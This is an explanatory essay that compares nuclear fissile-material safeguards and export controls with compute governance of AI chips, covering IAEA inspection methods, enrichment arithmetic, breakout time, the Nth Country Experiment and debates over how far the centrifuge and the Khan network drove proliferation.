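# Does Controlling a Dangerous Capability Require Controlling Its Hardware? Fissile Material, AI Chips and Controls Without a Physical Input

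## What does it mean to tie control to hardware?

A few technologies give their holders a *dangerous capability*, the ability to cause harm on a very large scale. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, and many researchers and officials expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to become another. Governments that want to limit who has such a capability often look for a *physical input*, a material or machine needed to produce or use it. For nuclear weapons, the input is fissile material, chiefly highly enriched uranium and plutonium. For AI, the usual candidate is the specialised chip on which developers train and run large models. These chips supply *compute*, or computing power, and governing AI through them is called *compute governance*.

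Every atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) notes that both are very difficult and expensive to produce. An AI model, by contrast, is a file once it exists, and copying it uses up nothing scarce. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the largest freely downloadable models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

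### Training, inference and the counting of compute

A large AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called *weights*. During *training*, the developer runs huge amounts of text or other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until its predictions improve. *Inference* is the use of the finished model, as when a computer uses the weights to answer a question someone has typed. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone may download.

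Both activities require enormous amounts of simple arithmetic. The work is measured in floating point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication, and the speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). An American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, assume that a training run achieves 30 per cent of the peak. At that rate, a single H100 would need more than 10,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 100,000 of them would need about 39 days.

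*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a *compute threshold*, the amount of compute above which a rule applies, can be set in total FLOP or in FLOP/s. Total FLOP measures the computation in a training run, while FLOP/s measures the speed of a collection of chips that could carry one out. FLOP/s therefore suits an inspector who can see the chips but not what they are running.

Running an AI model takes far fewer chips (GPUs) than training it. By Barnett's figures, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Running models, or inference, still takes up most of the world's AI compute, according to Sastry and colleagues, because companies serve millions of users at once. A thief using one stolen copy for one purpose would not need the data centres that these companies do.

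### Four kinds of control

*Supply control* means deciding who may obtain the physical input. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks nuclear material through accounting, seals, cameras and inspections, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) stresses that export controls are handled by states and by arrangements among them, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The AI counterpart is American export rules, which *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes as limiting the processing performance of chips that companies may sell to certain regions.

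A *built-in control* is a mechanism inside or attached to the hardware that keeps working after someone has obtained the hardware. Nuclear weapons have permissive action links, coded locks that require more than one authorised person to open. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, write that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because each side gained if the other's weapons were hard to misuse. The equivalents for AI chips are mostly proposals. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* lists several, including chips that report their own activity, firmware that runs only under a licence, and a "kill switch" for the whole chip.

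*Capability-level control* limits the capability itself or access to it. One example is secrecy about how to build a bomb, though those secrets leaked. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites one that documents how Soviet spying undermined the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. An AI company uses this kind of control when it keeps a model's weights on its own servers and sells only the answers, or when it trains the model to refuse certain requests.

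The remaining type is *institutional control*, which relies on law, norms, licensing, audit or agreement rather than a scarce physical input. The Outer Space Treaty bans states from stationing nuclear weapons in space, although a state with warheads and rockets already has the equipment to do so. For AI, Klyman and Piliero want governments to require companies to assess the risks of advanced commercial models before deploying them.

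Real arrangements mix these. An export licence is a legal rule as well as a control on a machine, and somebody has to enforce it. *How to Catch a GPU* divides any international AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them, and technical mechanisms that check compliance; only the last involves chips. A law can also refer to compute without controlling any hardware. The 10^26 threshold in the executive order determined which developers had to report, but it denied nobody a chip. A useful test is whether the measure would still work if the input became cheap and plentiful, as a reporting duty would but an export ban would not.

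### What makes an input governable

Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but Sastry and colleagues cite four properties to justify focusing on chips.

Compute is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and it sits in a large building with its own power supply. A controller can therefore form a picture of who is able to train a large model without relying on what developers choose to disclose. (Finding the building does not reveal which programs run inside it.)

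Compute is *excludable*, meaning that the holder of a chip can stop others from using it, most crudely by disconnecting the network cable. A chip running one job is also unavailable for another. A controller can therefore withhold compute from an applicant, or take it away later from someone who breaks a rule.

Computing hardware is *quantifiable*, so a controller can set thresholds and quotas and check compliance. Chips come in whole numbers, with known speeds and memory. There is no comparable measure of a research team's talent.

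Finally, AI chips come from a *concentrated supply chain*. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues reported that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and that Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design. Steps like these are *chokepoints*, meaning that few suppliers can perform them and users cannot avoid them. A controller therefore needs the cooperation of only a handful of firms and their governments, and can record chips as they leave the factory. Both make the chips easier to find, count and withhold.

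Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and rate algorithms and trained models lower on most of them. They do not rate uranium or distinguish secret models and methods from released ones, although secrecy greatly affects excludability. The table adds ratings for uranium and makes that distinction.

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
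| Detectable | High: it is radioactive | High in bulk, low for a few chips | Low: one file among many | Low |
| Excludable | High: guards can lock it away | High | Medium while the developer keeps them, close to nil after release | Close to nil |
| Quantifiable | High: weight and degree of enrichment | High: number and speed | Low: file size is a poor guide to ability | Medium: efficiency is measurable, spread is not |
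| Concentrated supply | Moderate: 6 to 59 makers for each controlled dual-use item | Very high: a single maker at some steps | High among leading developers, nil after release | Nil |

Model weights fit this comparison awkwardly. They start out with a few well-guarded owners, but most of the ability to control them can be lost in an afternoon. Bomb designs have leaked too, but anyone who reads one still has to obtain the uranium, whereas someone who receives a released model skips the expensive stage, which is training.

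A high rating also describes only what a controller could do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that policies that invoke hardware controls tend to assume the controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it. Chips are countable, but it takes further evidence to show that an inspector has counted all of them.

### Necessary, sufficient, or just easier

Arguments for governing AI through chips tend to run three claims together, and the evidence bears on each of them differently.

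One claim is that hardware control is *necessary*, meaning that no arrangement will hold without it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs, calls its scheme "a necessary safeguard". Sastry and colleagues explicitly say that their arguments do not establish necessity. They do argue that rules on the use of finished models would not be enough alone against the most severe risks, because a copy runs on so little hardware that regulators could hardly find them all. Controls must therefore start earlier, during development, and compute looks like the most workable target. This is a good reason to try controlling chips first, but it doesn't prove that nothing else could work.

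Evidence that hardware control isn't necessary would be a dangerous capability that people wanted and could have built from ordinary ingredients, but that law, norms or secrecy kept in check for a long time. If hardly anyone wanted a weapon, its absence is little evidence that the treaty banning it worked.

Few people say explicitly that hardware control is *sufficient*, though a proposal can imply it by controlling only the chips. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute with an author on the Sastry report, stresses that the report does not offer compute governance as a complete solution. One clear case of the capability getting out while the chips stayed under control would refute sufficiency. Theft of the weights would be such a case, and a small specialised model might be another. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23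 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took, so a harmful model of that size would fall far below a threshold meant for general-purpose systems. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute that a given result requires. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined whether caps on compute would slow the discovery of such algorithms, and concluded that the caps probably need to be combined with legal frameworks or other measures.

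The most modest claim is that a scarce physical input makes control *easier*, meaning cheaper, more reliable or simpler to check. It could be true even if the other two claims are false. It is also the hardest to test, because it compares the actual world with one in which the input was common. It would look weaker if states with equal access to the material behaved very differently for political reasons, which would suggest that control depends more on politics than on the material. Hardware controls that do more harm than good would also count against it. For example, Sastry and colleagues raise the possibility that denying chips to China strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain beyond American reach.

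### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on it turned out to need fissile material. Bostrom asks what would have followed if the bomb had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

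Bostrom's imagined Szilard first tries secrecy. If he asks colleagues to stop publishing and gives no reason, few will listen, and if he gives the reason, he spreads the secret. (The real Szilard did campaign for secrecy about fission. Hatz cites a study that found his success limited or ambiguous at best.) Next, the American government bans research in nuclear physics. Universities close their departments, the displaced physicists wonder what the danger is, some of them work it out, and one eventually talks. Scientists abroad would have discovered it in any case. After the first cities are destroyed, governments try to control the ingredients. They cannot eliminate metal, but they can outlaw glass and seize batteries. People hide supplies and broken panes lie everywhere, so enforcement comes to rely on paid informants, police raids and executions on the spot, in what Bostrom calls the optimistic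 scenario.

In the terms used above, capability-level control fails first, then an institutional ban, and finally supply control, because the materials are too common to restrict. He writes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

The story contains no observations, and its result depends on assumptions that Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He assumes that states cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime, that no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and that human motives vary so much that a few people would cause destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". If *N* people can build the weapon and a fraction *p* of them would use it, the expected number of users is *N* × *p*. Bostrom finds it plausible that *p* exceeds one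 in a million. At one in a million, the expected number of attackers is 8,000 if eight billion people can build the weapon and 0.1 if only 100,000 can.

So anything that keeps *N* small would work, and a rare skill might work as well as a rare metal. The scenario removes both the scarce material and the difficult engineering, so we can't use it to determine which of them protected the real world. Bostrom's milder variant also suggests that skill and effort can limit the danger. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky, low-yield device, he thinks most cities might well survive. He adds that the same level of difficulty would be ruinous for a biological agent able to kill billions from a single release, so the harm each attack can do matters as much as how easy it is to carry out.

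The economist Robin Hanson, replying to a draft of Bostrom's paper, doubted the trend towards mass destruction by individuals and warned of the dangers of relying too much on governance. A summary of his reply appears under Hanson (2018), *Vulnerable world hypothesis*.

Even taken at face value, the thought experiment better supports the claim that controlling hardware makes a capability easier to control than the claim that it is necessary. Bostrom thinks that a world with easy nukes could in principle survive through institutional control, without a scarce material to restrict, but this would require near-total surveillance. States would need to intercept anyone who began to prepare an attack, and he illustrates this with a tag around every person's neck that streams video and sound to monitoring stations. For dangers that states themselves pose, he adds global governance strong enough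 to bind them.

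## How does control of uranium and plutonium work?

Bostrom's imagined governments failed because people already had metal and glass at home. Uranium ore is not especially rare either, but a state has to put the ore through several industrial steps before it can make a bomb. Most of the control over nuclear weapons takes place at those steps.

### From ore to weapon

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. These are isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. A uranium bomb needs a high concentration of uranium-235, and weapon designers want about 90 per cent. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 as low enriched and uranium with 20 per cent or more as high enriched.

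Controls on uranium mining are light. Most states without nuclear weapons have signed a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*, which covers all their peaceful nuclear material but exempts mining and ore processing from inspection. These states must still report most international shipments of uranium concentrate. Those that have also accepted an *additional protocol*, which gives the IAEA more information and access, must report on their mines.

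A conversion plant purifies the concentrate and, if the uranium will be enriched, turns it into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed. The full safeguards procedures begin once the uranium is pure enough for a fuel factory or an enrichment plant.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants separate them using their small difference in mass. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride at very high speed, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall, and a stream slightly richer in uranium-235 leaves at one end. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, write that even first-generation machines need only 30 to 40 stages in series to reach weapon levels, with more machines in parallel to increase the flow. The Nuclear Suppliers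 Group, made up of exporting states, lists equipment made specially for enrichment and dual-use items that could contribute to it, and its members restrict sales of both.

The plutonium route avoids high enrichment. Inside a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. A *reprocessing* plant then separates the plutonium from the used fuel. It can do this chemically because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but the fuel is so radioactive that the plant needs heavy shielding and remote handling. Controllers therefore watch the reactors, the used fuel and any reprocessing plant.

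After that, only storage and bomb-making remain, and there is little time left to react. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium or high enriched uranium metal into finished bomb components in 7 to 10 days. Its estimates are one to three weeks for oxides and other pure compounds, one to three months for used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low enriched uranium. All of these assume that the state has already built the workshops, tested the process and made all the non-nuclear parts. Control of material in a vault consists mainly of guards, locks and frequent counting.

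### How much work enrichment takes

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in *separative work units*. A unit describes how much sorting a plant does; it is not a measure of energy. The plant splits a mass *F* of feed into a product *P* and a waste stream *W*, known as the tails. If *x* is the fraction of uranium-235 in each stream, the formula that Wood and colleagues give for the work is:

ΔU = *P*·V(*x*ₚ) + *W*·V(*x*w) − *F*·V(*x*f), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

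The physicist Paul Dirac derived V, the *value function*, which measures how well separated a batch of uranium is. V is zero for an equal mixture of uranium-235 and uranium-238 and grows without limit as the batch approaches either pure isotope. To calculate the separative work, multiply each stream's V by its mass, then subtract the total for what went in from the total for what came out.

Take one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium, made from natural uranium (0.711 per cent) with tails of 0.3 per cent. All the uranium-235 in the feed must end up in either the product or the tails, which fixes the amount of feed at (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kilograms. The plant discards the other 217. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the work is:

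1.758 + (217.25 × 5.771) − (218.25 × 4.869) ≈ 193 units

The IAEA plans its inspections around a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made. For high enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. At 90 per cent enrichment, that comes to 27.8 kilograms of uranium, which takes about 5,400 units of enrichment work and six tonnes of natural uranium to produce. The plant outputs that Wood and colleagues report for an early Pakistani centrifuge imply roughly three units per machine per year, so about 1,800 such machines could produce this amount in a year.

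Most of the effort in enriching uranium to weapons grade goes into the early stages. The table applies the same formula to one significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, with tails of 0.3 per cent throughout.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work still to do | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 units | 0% |
| Reactor fuel, 3.5% | 780 kg | 1,980 units | 63% |
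| Reactor fuel, 5% | 530 kg | 1,540 units | 71% |
| The 20% line | 126 kg | 510 units | 90% |

Enriching natural uranium to 3.5 per cent, a level used in reactor fuel, takes nearly two-thirds of the work needed to enrich it to 90 per cent. About one atom in 140 is uranium-235 in natural uranium, compared with about one in 29 at 3.5 per cent. By that point the plant has removed about four-fifths of the unwanted atoms, so it has much less material left to sort.

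### Breakout time

A state that owns a fuel plant could do the first 63 per cent of the work openly, under inspection. *Breakout time* is how long it would need, after deciding to break its commitments, to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. It is roughly the remaining separative work divided by the plant's capacity, plus any time spent rearranging the equipment.

Wood and colleagues calculated the output of two plants, one with 1,968 early centrifuges and one with 5,904. Starting from natural uranium, the larger plant could make about 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year by feeding its own product back through the machines, so one significant quantity would take over eight months. Starting from uranium already enriched to 3.5 per cent, the smaller plant could make 90 kilograms a year, or one significant quantity in about 16 weeks. The larger plant could make three times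 as much, or one significant quantity in five to six weeks.

These figures cover only the material, and the state would still have to build the weapon. They also depend heavily on the stockpile, so Wood and colleagues propose storing enriched uranium away from the plant as an oxide, which would have to be converted back to gas before it could be fed into a centrifuge. This would help with small plants, but a state with a large plant could break out quickly even from natural uranium. A plant that fuels a single commercial reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

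### How inspectors check

Safeguards start with the state's own declarations, which an IAEA guide for governments calls the basis of the agency's verification work. The state describes the design of each facility, reports how much nuclear material it holds, and then reports every transfer in or out. Inspectors visit to check that the facility matches the declared design and that its records match the state's reports.

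The *material balance* tests whether the numbers add up. Inspectors and operators divide a site into areas and compare the books with a physical count at the end of each period:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose an area starts with 500 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 180. The books now show 520 kilograms. If the count finds 519, one kilogram is unaccounted for. With countable items such as sealed fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and anything else requires an investigation. With powders, liquids and gases, some discrepancy is normal, because instruments are imprecise and material sticks to the inside of pipes.

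Measurement error is a real weakness at large plants. The IAEA expects an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of about 0.2 per cent when an enrichment plant closes its material balance, and 1 per cent at a plant that reprocesses plutonium. If a reprocessing plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium in a period, one standard deviation is 8 kilograms. That is also the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, so enough for a bomb could go missing within ordinary measurement error.

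Seals and cameras help to cover this gap, and they save inspectors from measuring everything again on each visit. A seal joins the moving parts of a container so that nobody can open it without leaving evidence. Some seals have a battery and a fibre-optic loop and log each opening, while simpler ones have a unique pattern that an inspector can compare with a record. Cameras record the places where material might move. Both help to counter the concealment methods that the IAEA lists. For example, a state might swap real fuel assemblies for dummies, falsify its shipping records, or borrow material from another site during an inspection. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, so inspectors measure the material itself to check.

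Inspectors take *environmental samples* to look for work that the state never declared. They wipe their own hands and clothes first, in case they brought contamination with them, and then wipe equipment and walls with very clean cotton cloth. Laboratories check the samples for traces of uranium and plutonium. Particles of highly enriched uranium in a plant that supposedly makes only reactor fuel need an explanation, but they may have come from second-hand equipment, as seemed to be the case in Iran.

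The IAEA bases how often and how thoroughly it inspects on two goals. It aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity (the quantity goal) and to do so soon enough for other states to respond (the timeliness goal). In the 2001 edition of its glossary, it set the time limit for detection at one month for separated plutonium and high enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and one year for low enriched and natural uranium. It allowed longer in states where it had found no sign of undeclared activity. For material accounting, it aimed for a 90 per cent chance of detection where it wanted high assurance and accepted 20 per cent where it wanted low assurance.

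Both goals depend partly on budget. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading the significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which Moore thinks would greatly increase costs for a chronically underfunded agency. The one-year goal for low enriched uranium is also long compared with a breakout time of under six weeks. Inspectors at an enrichment plant therefore have to check that the machines aren't enriching uranium beyond the level the state declared, as well as count the fuel.

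Hidden plants are harder to control. In the 1990s, after discovering undeclared material and activities in some states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA began to assess whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This effort led to the additional protocol of 1997. Wood and colleagues still regard a secret centrifuge plant as very difficult to find. It uses about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a food services building, whereas the older gaseous-diffusion plants used 10,000. Wood and colleagues suggest tracking unenriched uranium hexafluoride more closely, which would make it harder to supply a hidden plant.

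The IAEA's annual findings reflect this difference between declared and undeclared material. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in force that year. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, but could conclude this only for declared material in another 61. The recognised nuclear-weapon states face much less scrutiny because the IAEA chooses which facilities to inspect from a list they offer.

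Even when safeguards work as intended, they only detect violations. Wood and colleagues stress that the aim is to do so early enough for governments to stop the violation by political means. The IAEA has no power to seize a centrifuge, so the response depends on other states.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Putting all this effort into the material makes sense only if the material is harder to get than the design. In the 1960s, officials were asking which country would be the next to acquire the bomb, the "Nth country", and the American weapons laboratory at Livermore ran a test to see how far such a country could get without secret information.

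The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, has reconstructed how the test worked. In spring 1964, Livermore asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, using only published literature and the laboratory's computing support. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because they might have learned from an expert's facial expression that they were on the right track.

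They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core. A uranium gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, would have been quicker to design, but they considered implosion more efficient and a more interesting problem. By December 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a final draft of the design. It was detailed enough for a machine shop to work from, and the weapon would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, later told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

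According to the report, the imaginary country would also need a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process uranium and plutonium, at a typical cost of $60 million, to make 50 kilograms of plutonium. Running them would take several hundred staff and about $10 million a year. The design took three young physicists working in a library, so the comparison is fairly strong evidence that the design was not the main barrier.

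There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. The participants also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists did not. The Nuclear Museum cites an internal critique by F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, who found that Livermore's own detailed calculations disagreed with the participants', but the critique is too heavily redacted to show how much this mattered. *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012) points out that the participants never had to produce fissile material, cast explosives or safely assemble a device. The experiment showed that a capable team could produce a credible design on paper, but not how much hands-on skill a real programme would need.

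### Was it an accident of physics?

Some writers conclude that the world was lucky that uranium's physical properties make it easier to control. Uranium-235 is scarce in nature and hard to separate from uranium-238, and ordinary power reactors run on uranium with a much lower share of it than bombs need. An inspector can therefore learn something about an owner's intentions by measuring a sample. If power stations had needed uranium enriched to 90 per cent, every fuel store would contain bomb material, and the IAEA's one-month goal would apply to all of them.

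Enriching uranium would have been easier in the distant past, because uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238. Two billion years ago, natural uranium contained about 3.7 per cent uranium-235, which is close to the level in modern reactor fuel. Nearly two-thirds of the work needed to enrich today's natural uranium to weapons grade would already have been done.

The argument explains convincingly why a bottleneck exists, but it overstates how neatly physics separates peaceful from military use. The gap between 3.5 and 90 per cent enrichment is smaller than it looks when measured by the work needed to cross it. Plutonium has no comparable gap, because any reactor running on ordinary uranium fuel makes some. Technology has also weakened the bottleneck. A gaseous-diffusion stage improved the ratio of the two uranium isotopes by at most 0.4 per cent, while a typical centrifuge improves it by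 20 to 50 per cent, so enrichment plants have become smaller and easier to hide.

It's also hard to say what would have happened if physics had made nuclear weapons harder to control. States might have accepted much stricter inspections, given up nuclear power, or failed to control the weapons at all. Even though uranium and plutonium can be measured, governments still had to agree to let inspectors measure them.

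### Locks on finished warheads

Permissive action links, the coded locks mentioned earlier, instead protect a finished warhead from unauthorized use by people who already have it, such as thieves, a rogue crew or the forces of an allied country where it is stationed. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, initially on weapons it kept in Europe. The lock prevents anyone from arming the warhead without the correct code, and later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

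A lock of this kind delays a thief but leaves the fissile material in the warhead. A thief who cannot set off the warhead might still take it apart and use the metal in a new device. The IAEA estimates that making new components could take as little as 7 to 10 days, but only for someone who already has a working facility and the other bomb parts.

A permissive action link, a code lock on a nuclear weapon, can keep the weapon under its government's control, but it cannot stop a government from acquiring one. A state that builds its own weapon decides whether to fit a lock and sets the codes for any it fits. Limits on the number of nuclear states therefore have to apply earlier, to the uranium and plutonium.

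## Did the material or the politics limit the spread of nuclear weapons?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, up from five in 1964. Enriching uranium became much easier over the same period, so the number should have risen faster if producing fissile material had been the main obstacle. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, quotes Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who argued for proliferation, calling its pace "glacial". The record suggests that controls on material delayed the weaker programmes and gave inspectors something to check. Political decisions better explain why most states that could have built a bomb never did.

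### Kemp's case against relying on technology controls

The gas centrifuge could have worked in the Second World War. Wellerstein (2012) recounts in *Zippe's Centrifuges* that the Manhattan Project gave all its centrifuge research to one physicist, Jesse Beams. His machines never ran reliably, and the project dropped the method in 1944. In the early 1950s Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, and a few colleagues solved the problems Beams had faced. They balanced the rotor on the tip of a needle, which almost eliminated friction. Loose bearings let the rotor settle around its centre of mass, and electromagnetic fields turned it, as in an electric motor. Engineers had known most of these techniques since about 1900. Enrichment was hard in 1945 partly because one laboratory had missed a good design.

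Secrecy came too late to help much. Zippe repeated his centrifuge work at the University of Virginia in 1958 and 1959, and his progress reports, with diagrams, seem to have been unclassified. The American government tried to classify the technology in 1960, but Europeans had made the main advances and could continue without an American security clearance. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that Atomic Energy Commission staff advised that classification could slow the spread of only the latest improvements. They also recommended safeguards on centrifuge exports and controls on the uranium trade.

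R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and former State Department adviser, argues that the technical barrier has since largely disappeared. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with previously secret American and British government studies, and concluded that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives a slightly different count in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, where he writes that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without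 outside help.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces Kemp's comparison of a small centrifuge plant with the wartime gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

| | Gaseous diffusion at Oak Ridge | Small centrifuge plant of the 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 12,000 at the wartime peak | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |
| Building | 44 acres under one roof | The size of a high-school cafeteria |
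| Electricity | Nearly three times Detroit's consumption | One diesel generator |

The small plant would make enough uranium for one bomb a year, and Kemp estimated that it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Oak Ridge served a much larger programme, which explains part of the contrast. Still, the electricity figure is plausible. Wood and colleagues think a 500-square-metre building could hold a secret plant for enriching reactor-grade uranium to weapon grade. At the 160 watts per square metre typical of centrifuge plants, it would draw about 80 kilowatts.

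Such low electricity use makes a centrifuge plant hard to find. Wellerstein describes how the CIA discovered a Soviet gaseous-diffusion plant from a magazine photograph of an electrical station near Sverdlovsk. Over several months, analysts matched the equipment in the picture to known users of electricity and found that a huge amount was unaccounted for. A small centrifuge plant would use too little to be noticed this way. It also leaks very little gas, because most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, and Wood and colleagues write that nobody could detect the leaks from more than a few kilometres away. Montgomery is more hopeful about detection, noting that heat from the building probably revealed a covert enrichment site at Kangson in North Korea, although a site like that may be easier to spot than the small plant Kemp describes.

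Kemp concludes that policy should again focus on why states want nuclear weapons. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview about the article, he recommends reducing security threats to states and making nuclear weapons a source of shame instead of status. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but did not go on to build nuclear weapons. He suggests that most such states value their economic and security ties with countries like the United States more than a bomb.

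Kemp's twenty histories cover countries that started centrifuge programmes, so they are weaker evidence about countries that never tried, some of which may have expected to fail. Kemp also accepts that running a research and development programme remains difficult. He thinks that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because of their own political and bureaucratic institutions.

### How much time did export controls buy?

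Kemp does not want to abolish export controls. According to Jenkins, Kemp accepts that these controls force states to develop centrifuges at home, spend time fixing faults and settle for poorer machines. The disagreement is over how much this delay is worth.

Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, thinks the barriers are still fairly high. He estimates that developing the technology to enrich uranium on a meaningful scale would cost at least a few hundred million dollars, whereas Kemp's $20 million is the price of one small plant. Acton also points out that Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all use centrifuges based on technology taken illicitly from Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. The trouble these states took to get it suggests that designing their own centrifuges would have been hard, though they may simply have expected the stolen design to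 save time.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for Urenco in the Netherlands in the 1970s, was behind those transfers. After India's nuclear test of 1974, he copied centrifuge blueprints and later took the information home. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* describes how Pakistan sent agents to its embassies to buy what it could not make. The resulting plant produced the uranium for Pakistan's first bomb. Khan then sold old parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. He also made Iraq an offer, but the Iraqis feared a sting and declined.

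Montgomery argues that Khan's help slowed his customers down, even though his sales look like a failure of supply control. Urenco had already abandoned the design that Khan stole, and his plans were incomplete and inaccurate. The plans also lacked *tacit knowledge*, the practical understanding people gain by doing a job and cannot fully write down, such as why the designers chose one material over another. The machine joined several rotor sections with flexible bellows, which made it much harder to build than a centrifuge with a single short rotor. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed the simpler kind themselves.

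Buying from Khan also exposed the buyers. All of them needed the same parts, so intelligence agencies knew what to look for. By 2000, American and British agencies knew that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya. In 2003 they tracked a cargo of parts all the way from the factory, which made it possible to intercept the *BBC China*, the ship carrying it. Libya agreed to dismantle its programme and most of the equipment went to the United States. (Libya may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip, so controls alone may not explain why it gave in.)

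Montgomery calls the overall result a success for non-proliferation, which seems too generous, since Pakistan got the bomb and Iran got an enrichment industry. His comparison of six years with two also assumes that Pakistan could have built a simple centrifuge as quickly as other countries did, although he says its industrial base was weak. If a country can design a simple centrifuge in two years, export controls offer little protection against a country that works alone. They seem to have worked best against states that tried to buy the technology.

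Statistical research has a similar problem. Montgomery draws on a count by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who found at least 14 transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002. Kroenig argues that such transfers speed up proliferation. Montgomery thinks they had limited success because the states that ask for help are often the ones least able to use it. If so, a simple comparison of states that received help with states that did not would make help look less effective than it is. Montgomery also cites research, including a study by Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks, finding that dictatorships built around one leader seek nuclear weapons more often but succeed less often. Poor government may therefore increase demand for the bomb while reducing the ability to make it.

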